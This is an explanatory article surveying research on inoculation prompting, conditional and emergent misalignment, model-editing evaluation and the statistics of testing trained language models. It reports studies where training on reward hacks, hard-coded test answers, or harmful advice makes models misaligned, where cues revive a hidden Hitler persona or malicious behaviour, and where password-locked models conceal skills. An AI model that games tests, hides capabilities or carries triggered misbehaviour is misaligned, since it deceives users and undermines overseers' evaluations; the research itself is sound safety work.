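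In a stranger case, researchers mixed 90 innocuous facts from Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner, with 3,000 ordinary examples. After ordinary training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as the 90 facts. The researchers then inoculated ten new models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They excluded one model that still gave its name as Hitler. Most of the others almost never did so without a system prompt, but with the inoculation prompt they did so in nearly 100% of answers. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought back the persona, as did an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, although the rate for a single prompt could vary from 0% in one model to 90% in another.

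Wording made a large difference here too. A second inoculation prompt, which asked for the answers a well-known 20th-century person might have given, suppressed the persona in every model, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back. Perhaps this prompt already made a historical figure likely, so training had less to add, whereas "an unexpected character" could be almost anyone.

### Answers the model wrote itself

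Most of these experiments used off-policy examples, meaning that something other than the model in training had written them. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, however, the model writes its own replies under the inoculation prompt, so they already have fairly high probability under that prompt, and the prompt should account for nearly all of the bad behaviour.

To test this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on either its own answers or Qwen's under the same prompt. They discarded answers containing a word that began with "a", because training a model on exactly what it would have written teaches it almost nothing. When the inoculation prompt was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to general questions 21.6% of the time after training on Qwen's falsehoods and 11.6% after training on its own. Training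 on its own falsehoods also led to no misalignment under similar but harmless prompts. In a related experiment, on-policy examples helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but did not help Qwen3-32B.

Written reasoning may help too. Anthropic's models reasoned before answering throughout their training, and a remark such as "the user wants a wrong answer" gives an innocent explanation for the falsehood that follows. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers generated without reasoning, and 3.1% of the time after training on reasoning and answers together. The rate was 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the empty markers around it, so only the drop from 6.3% to 3.1% can come from the content of the reasoning.

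Anthropic's better results could therefore come partly from on-policy training and partly from the reasoning. It may also matter that cheating on a coding test is less closely connected to general malice than Hitler's biography is. None of the experiments in *Conditional misalignment* used reinforcement learning, though, and MacDiarmid and colleagues measured their 75–90% reduction without the training prompt, so it is good evidence about ordinary use but little evidence about what the prompt would bring back. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried rewriting finished episodes to say that cheating was allowed and then fine-tuning on them, but this still produced misalignment, especially on tests where the model acted as an agent.

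### Inoculating only part of the data

If every training example carries the inoculation prompt, none of them shows how the model should behave without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) address this with a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, pairs the clean examples with a variety of prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, and puts the inoculation prompt on everything else. Clean examples made up 5% of their data, but the researchers repeated them until they accounted for 25% of training.

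In the Spanish example, this would mean adding some English answers in capitals under other prompts. These answers would push *b* down for Spanish and up for capitals, so the model would no longer have to infer both from examples that share one prompt.

The researchers tested stratified inoculation on six pairs of traits, including French with capitals and historical background with dangerous sports advice. Compared with standard inoculation, it reduced the unwanted trait in all six cases when nobody asked for it, and kept more of the wanted trait on average. It also caused less emergent misalignment on all three sets of harmful advice. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the choice of prompts also mattered. Training only on clean data produced less of the unwanted trait overall than stratified inoculation did, but it required twenty times as many clean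 examples.

Developers rarely know for certain which examples are clean. Mistakenly giving the inoculation prompt to clean examples did little harm, but treating bad examples as clean made the unwanted trait noticeably more common. Developers should therefore give doubtful examples the inoculation prompt. This makes the clean set smaller, but even a clean set of 1% of the data worked fairly well with enough repetition.

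Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried to weaken the trait under the inoculation prompt. When they swapped up to half of the bad answers under that prompt for clean ones, the trait became less common roughly in proportion. They also trained a model to show the trait only if the prompt included a password, which a developer could then delete from users' messages. With a wrong password, the model showed the trait much less, but sometimes still showed it.

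### Predicting which prompts revive a trait

A developer can't test every prompt, and the cues that revive a trait often look nothing like the inoculation prompt. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to predict these cues, using the model's hidden states. They inoculated two Qwen models with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training them on five kinds of harmful advice. The smaller model then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

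For each test prompt *t*, they recorded the model's activations *h* just before it began its reply, and calculated

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

where μ is the average of the same activations over the inoculated training examples. They compared this with a standard measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with how often a prompt revived the trait.

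| Trait and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation, which probably inflates the result for activations a little, but this can't explain a gap as large as the one for capitals. A developer could use this measure to sort thousands of candidate prompts and test the most suspicious first. But it can only rank prompts that someone has thought of, and the study doesn't show that similar activations cause the trait to return. Some prompts, such as those that ask for bad advice, may cause both the similar activations and the trait.

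### Marker tokens

If users can revive a trait by typing ordinary English, the developer can inoculate with something users can't type, such as the removable token of Africa and Holmes. To give the token its meaning, the researchers freeze the rest of the model and train the token on about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without, using tasks such as picking the answer that shows more of the trait. They then fine-tune the model with clean examples added, as in the stratified method.

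They tested for revival by typing the English inoculation prompt and close variations of it. On extreme-sports advice, these prompts produced misaligned answers from a Qwen model 32% of the time with stratified inoculation and 0.1% of the time with the new token. The results for other traits were much more mixed. This table shows how strongly the same model displayed each trait under these prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

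| Trait in the training data | Original model | Stratified, English prompt | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacks (score is for misalignment) | 12 | 15 | 2 |
| Hard-coding test answers | 32 | 76 | 30 |
| Confirming wrong answers | 51 | 50 | 62 |
| Harassment | 59 | 25 | 50 |

On hard-coding, the token returned the model to about its starting level. It worked poorly on sycophancy, both under the typed prompts and when nothing requested the trait. With no request, the model confirmed wrong answers 27% of the time, compared with 30% after training without inoculation and 18% with the stratified method. In the harmful-advice tasks, OLMo also lost part of the wanted trait with the new token, while controls trained on the same examples did not.

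O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, give a token its meaning earlier, in midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode for research purposes and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, using a system prompt that put it in quarantine mode, and tested it without that prompt.

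Risky advice fell from 49% to 21% of answers, and broader misalignment from 41% to 17%. Using the same system prompts without the documents did not help, which is further evidence that an inoculation prompt needs the right meaning. But ordinary inoculation prompts, in 64 wordings, reduced risky advice further, did about as well on broader misalignment, and better preserved harmless styles such as German. The benefits of midtraining did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to those used in training brought back some misalignment even without the token. Midtraining also takes far more work than writing a sentence, so there is little reason to prefer it yet.

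### Is the trait gone?

A trait is gone if, under every prompt, the trained model shows it no more often than the original model does. The comparison matters because most models will speak Spanish or play a villain when asked. By this standard, inoculation usually doesn't remove a trait. An inoculated GPT-4.1 is sometimes misaligned when a prompt tells it to seek the truth, and the original is not, so training must have added something that the ordinary tests missed.

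However, the method doesn't usually make things worse than training without it. When Wichers and colleagues explicitly asked for the unwanted behaviour, inoculated models mostly complied about as often as models trained on the same data without inoculation. The model trained on toxic replies was less abusive, but inoculation increased compliance in two of six models. It was clearly harmful in the case of the Hitler persona, which the inoculation prompt produced far more reliably than the original cue had.

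Gradient routing comes closer to removing the trait because the developer deletes the parameters that learned it. In Africa and Holmes's comparison, it leaked less of the unwanted trait than the new token on the main tasks, but it kept less of the wanted trait in Qwen and Gemma. On the hard-coding task, Gemma wrote correct code 32% of the time after gradient routing and 63% with the token. A developer may reasonably choose the token to keep more of the skill, even though it makes the unwanted trait conditional instead of removing it.

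Whether naming the trait is safe depends on the trait and on how likely users are to supply a cue that triggers it. Suppose the firm's two thousand refusals are curt, and it trains on them with the instruction "Be curt". Its assistant would then probably decline legal questions politely, but reply rudely to a customer in a hurry who types "keep it short". The firm could tolerate that, but it would be much harder to accept an assistant that turned malicious when a customer asked for an answer as a Python string.

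## What tests of specificity can show

An assistant that turns malicious only when a customer asks for a Python string will pass any test that doesn't include that request. Before releasing its model, the firm has to decide what to test and how much it can conclude from a good result.

### Acquisition, transfer and boundedness

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, measure three results of training:

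- Acquisition is whether the model learned the lesson. They average its accuracy on new questions like the training ones and on rewordings.
- Transfer is whether the model applies the lesson in new situations that call for it.
- Boundedness is whether the model withholds the lesson from similar-looking prompts where it doesn't apply.

For example, researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B that the capital of Norvessa, an invented country, is Lumo. They tested transfer by asking which city Norvessa is governed from, and boundedness by asking whether its capital is Merin. They also taught rules of behaviour, such as asking for the recipient when a user requests an email without naming one.

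| Lesson and training | Acquisition | Transfer | Boundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, before training | 0% | 15.3% | 99.3% |
| Facts, all layers trained | 89.6% | 82.0% | 33.3% |
| Facts, late layers only | 52.1% | 63.1% | 57.1% |
| Rules, before training | 2.0% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Rules, 2 examples of each | 96.0% | 92.7% | 0% |
| Rules, 10 examples of each | 94.0% | 94.2% | 89.6% |

The untrained model looked almost perfectly bounded on facts because it had no new facts to over-apply. After it learned the facts, it got two-thirds of the boundedness questions wrong.

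After two examples of each rule, the model scored 0% on cases where no rule applied. The correct response in these cases was a special label that the untrained model never gave either, so the model may not have learned the label yet. Ramnauth and Scassellati instead interpret the 0% as a sign that the model applied the rules everywhere.

High boundedness can also come from excessive caution. In a task about whether someone had completed a procedure, training only the late layers gave the highest boundedness (82%) but just 60% acquisition. That model classified 8.3% of the completed procedures as incomplete.

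These boundedness tests cover only prompts that resemble the lesson. For the firm, those would be questions like the novelist's about cross-examination. It would need separate tests for rashes, rudeness and everything else.

### How model editing made its tests harder

Model editing, where the target is a single fact, has similar measures, usually called efficacy, generalization (here, accuracy on rewordings) and specificity or locality. *MetaKE* (2026) defines specificity as the share of out-of-scope prompts for which the edit leaves the model's most likely answer unchanged.

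An influential earlier test, CounterFact, was more lenient. It contains 21,919 false statements to insert into a model, such as that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, when it was French. Researchers then query the model about other French speakers, such as Montesquieu. An answer counts as preserved if the model still assigns a higher probability to "French" than to "English", whatever else has changed.

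In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) made one change to this test by putting the edited statement before each question. The model therefore read that Darrieux's mother tongue was English just before completing the sentence about Montesquieu. The table shows the share of preserved answers for the model GPT-J. The methods ROME and MEMIT locate the parameters that seem to hold a fact and overwrite them.

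| Editing method | Original test | With the edited statement | Fall beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% | – |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 79% | 54% | 5 points |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 26 points |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 22 points |

The unedited model also did worse, perhaps because it tends to repeat words it has just read, so only the falls in the last column are evidence of damage from editing. MEMIT had the best specificity on the original test, and fine-tuning had the best on the harder one. But fine-tuning generalizes less well to rewordings of the edited fact.

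Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that editing one fact should also change some of a model's other answers. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also update its answer about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded it. Its answer about who his mother is should stay the same. A test that counted every change to other answers as damage would penalize the model for correctly updating the one about the founder's siblings.

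Cohen and colleagues built a test from 4,000 edits. They scored only edits that had worked, using related facts that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Average accuracy across models and methods ranged from 38% to 66%. With GPT-2, the three editing methods preserved only 34% to 39% of the facts about the edited person that should have stayed the same. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any parameters, worked better, and with LLaMA it beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points.

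Cohen and colleagues' test covers only facts within two steps of the edit. They note that it doesn't check whether changing a model's answer about the capital of France also changes its answer about the population of Poland, and that nobody knows how to determine automatically which distant facts an edit should affect.

### High scores and what they hid

Even the evidence that edits worked was weak. Many tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it replied, and cut the reply off at the length of that answer. When Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let models answer without this help in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. One edited model gave the right answer, "April 1st", but then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

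Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another, and average locality fell to 21.3%. Without one method, GRACE, the average would be about 4%. GRACE scored 100% on locality, but only about 2% of its edits succeeded.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether an edited model still gives the new answer when the prompt includes the word "not". After MEMIT edited Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new answer 98.2% of the time on one dataset. It still gave that answer 69.4% of the time when the prompt was negated, for example by saying that a person's mother tongue "is not". Some of this may come from language models' general trouble with negation. The paper claims that editing methods collapse on all four of its datasets, but MEMIT's rate with "not" was only 6.2% on one of them.

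A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), tests whether specificity scores respond to actual damage. Liu, Xu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits, varying the penalty for disturbing other knowledge by a factor of 10,000. They compared a CounterFact-style score with how often the edited and original models agreed on the most likely next token.

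| Penalty | CounterFact-style score | Same next token as before |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 89.3% | 100% |
| 100 times the usual | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Usual | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| One-hundredth of the usual | 87.1% | 74.1% |

The usual score hardly changes, but the direct comparison shows that editing changed the first token of the reply for about a quarter of the prompts. The share of answers that became wrong may be different, because a harmless switch from "The" to "It" counts as a change, and an error later in the reply may not be counted.

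Newer methods may do better on stricter tests. *ALOE* (2026) compares whole replies with those of the unedited model. On Qwen3-8B, ROME's locality was 20% or lower. The paper's own method scored at least 98.1% across three models and three benchmarks, after up to 1,301 edits. This is encouraging, but the result comes from the method's inventors. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) reports that methods with success rates above 90% on the usual tests have clear weaknesses on a broader test that samples from the model's internal representations.

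### How much 800 good answers prove

Suppose the firm asks its assistant 800 medical questions and it refuses none of them. If its true refusal rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)⁸⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.37%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the refusal rate is below about 0.4%. For any large number of answers *n* without a refusal, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. A rate of 0.37% would still mean 3,700 refusals in a million medical questions. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 answers without a refusal.

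Several common practices make the result weaker than it looks:

- Many studies of emergent misalignment rely on eight selected questions. If the 800 answers were 100 replies to each of eight questions, they would say little about other questions. If each question either always causes a failure or never does, eight successes only show that fewer than about 31% of similar questions cause one.
- If the scoring method recognises only half of the failures, the limit doubles to about 0.75%.
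- A developer may test many versions of a model and release one that passes. If 20 versions each had a failure rate of 0.37%, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%.

Even a perfect test supports claims only about prompts from the same population as its own. The 800 medical questions don't test how the model behaves on tax questions, or on medical questions in Welsh if none were included.

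### One bad context in a good average

The firm can't list every context outside its intended scope. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether a prompt contains code or mentions a date, already give more than a million combinations. Users also bring contexts that didn't exist when the firm wrote its tests.

Sampling test prompts from real traffic avoids having to list contexts, but it can easily miss a rare one. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for a Python string, and a model gives harmful answers to those prompts 25% of the time and never to others. Its average failure rate is 0.025%. A test of 800 random prompts would find no failures 82% of the time, whereas a test of 20 prompts that all asked for a Python string would find at least one 99.7% of the time.

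Reporting the worst context separately helps, but chance alone can make a context look bad. If a model fails 5% of the time in each of 100 contexts, and the firm collects 20 answers per context, there is about an 80% chance that at least one context will show a failure rate of 20% or more. The firm should test the worst contexts again with new answers before concluding that the model fails more often there.

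### Looking for changes on purpose

Matched prompts are the most direct way to test a suspected cue. The firm asks each question with and without a feature of the training data, such as its system prompt or a mention of a landlord, and does this for both the original and the trained model. It then calculates

(trained with cue − trained without) − (original with cue − original without)

The last column of the GPT-J table comes from this subtraction, which separates the effect of training from the effect the cue has on any model. But it can test only cues that someone thinks of, and conditional misalignment sometimes returns with cues that look harmless, such as an instruction to seek the truth.

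Researchers can compare a model's replies from before and after training without first suspecting a particular cue. A computer can count how often each word appears in two large sets of replies, which could reveal a rise in the word "goblin" before anyone notices it. The comparison will also flag intended changes and harmless rewording, so people still have to judge the results. It misses faults that appear only on prompts outside the sample, and any fault the original model already had.

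Examining a model's internals can reveal a change that its sampled replies don't show. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reported that a narrowly trained model's activations on unrelated text often reveal the subject of its training. However, a changed feature may have little effect on behaviour, and an important change may be spread across features that nobody can interpret. The traces may also be much weaker after broader training.

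Monitoring after release covers the prompts people actually send, including those no tester would have invented. This is how users and staff noticed OpenAI's goblins. But people encounter the fault before the developer does. Monitoring is also much better at catching a strange word than subtly wrong medical advice, which neither the user nor an automated monitor may recognise as wrong. And if the firm reviews 1% of a million conversations, the Python fault above would appear in only two or three of those it reads.

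### From small experiments to full-scale training

Most of the experiments on emergent misalignment and inoculation fine-tune a finished model on a few thousand examples of one kind. Large developers usually train on a much broader mixture. *Narrow finetuning is different*, a forum post about this gap, gives three main reasons why results might not carry over:

- Narrow data leaves most of a model's behaviour out of the training loss, so strange behaviour can arise that broader data would have prevented.
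- Training on one subject can make the model over-represent that subject everywhere.
- What the model learns may be more fragile, meaning that it survives changes of context less well.

The first two could make side effects look larger than they would be in full-scale training. Fragility could make a learned behaviour look easier to remove than it would be after such training.

One of the post's authors saw the second problem while teaching models false facts. The models sometimes mentioned the facts in barely related conversations, and an informal analysis found signs of the facts in their activations before any relevant question was asked. When the author mixed the training documents with generic data, the models still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less prominent. A method for detecting hidden beliefs might therefore work on the first models but fail on those trained with the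 mixed data.

Earlier work on "password-locked" models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, had measured how much training it takes to bring back the hidden skill. A researcher who had worked on these models replied with a rough estimate of the error in those results. The researcher compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on a toy task, and guessed that the results understated the number of examples needed by a factor of 2 to 10, and by no more than 100. The toy task was too simple for the estimate to be very reliable.

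Differences between models add more uncertainty. When Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated their experiments on five models, the model explained 34% of the variation in the effect of layer choice, and the kind of lesson explained 25%. Some patterns held in all five. For example, facts always transferred better after training late layers than after training early ones. The direction of an effect is therefore more likely to carry over to another model than its size.

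The post also gives reasons to take narrow experiments seriously. Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune models on their own data, which is what the firm does with its two thousand refusals. A well-understood mechanism can also justify a prediction about other kinds of training.

Another reader argued that every method except pretraining is narrow, and that leading models have the same problems. The reply was that this is a matter of degree, because researchers' fine-tuning is narrower still. If so, researchers can measure how much the difference matters by adding the narrow examples to a broader mixture, as the post recommends, and checking whether the side effect remains. They would have to test with the training cues present, because after training on a broader mixture, a side effect can persist without showing up in answers to general questions, as happened with insecure code.
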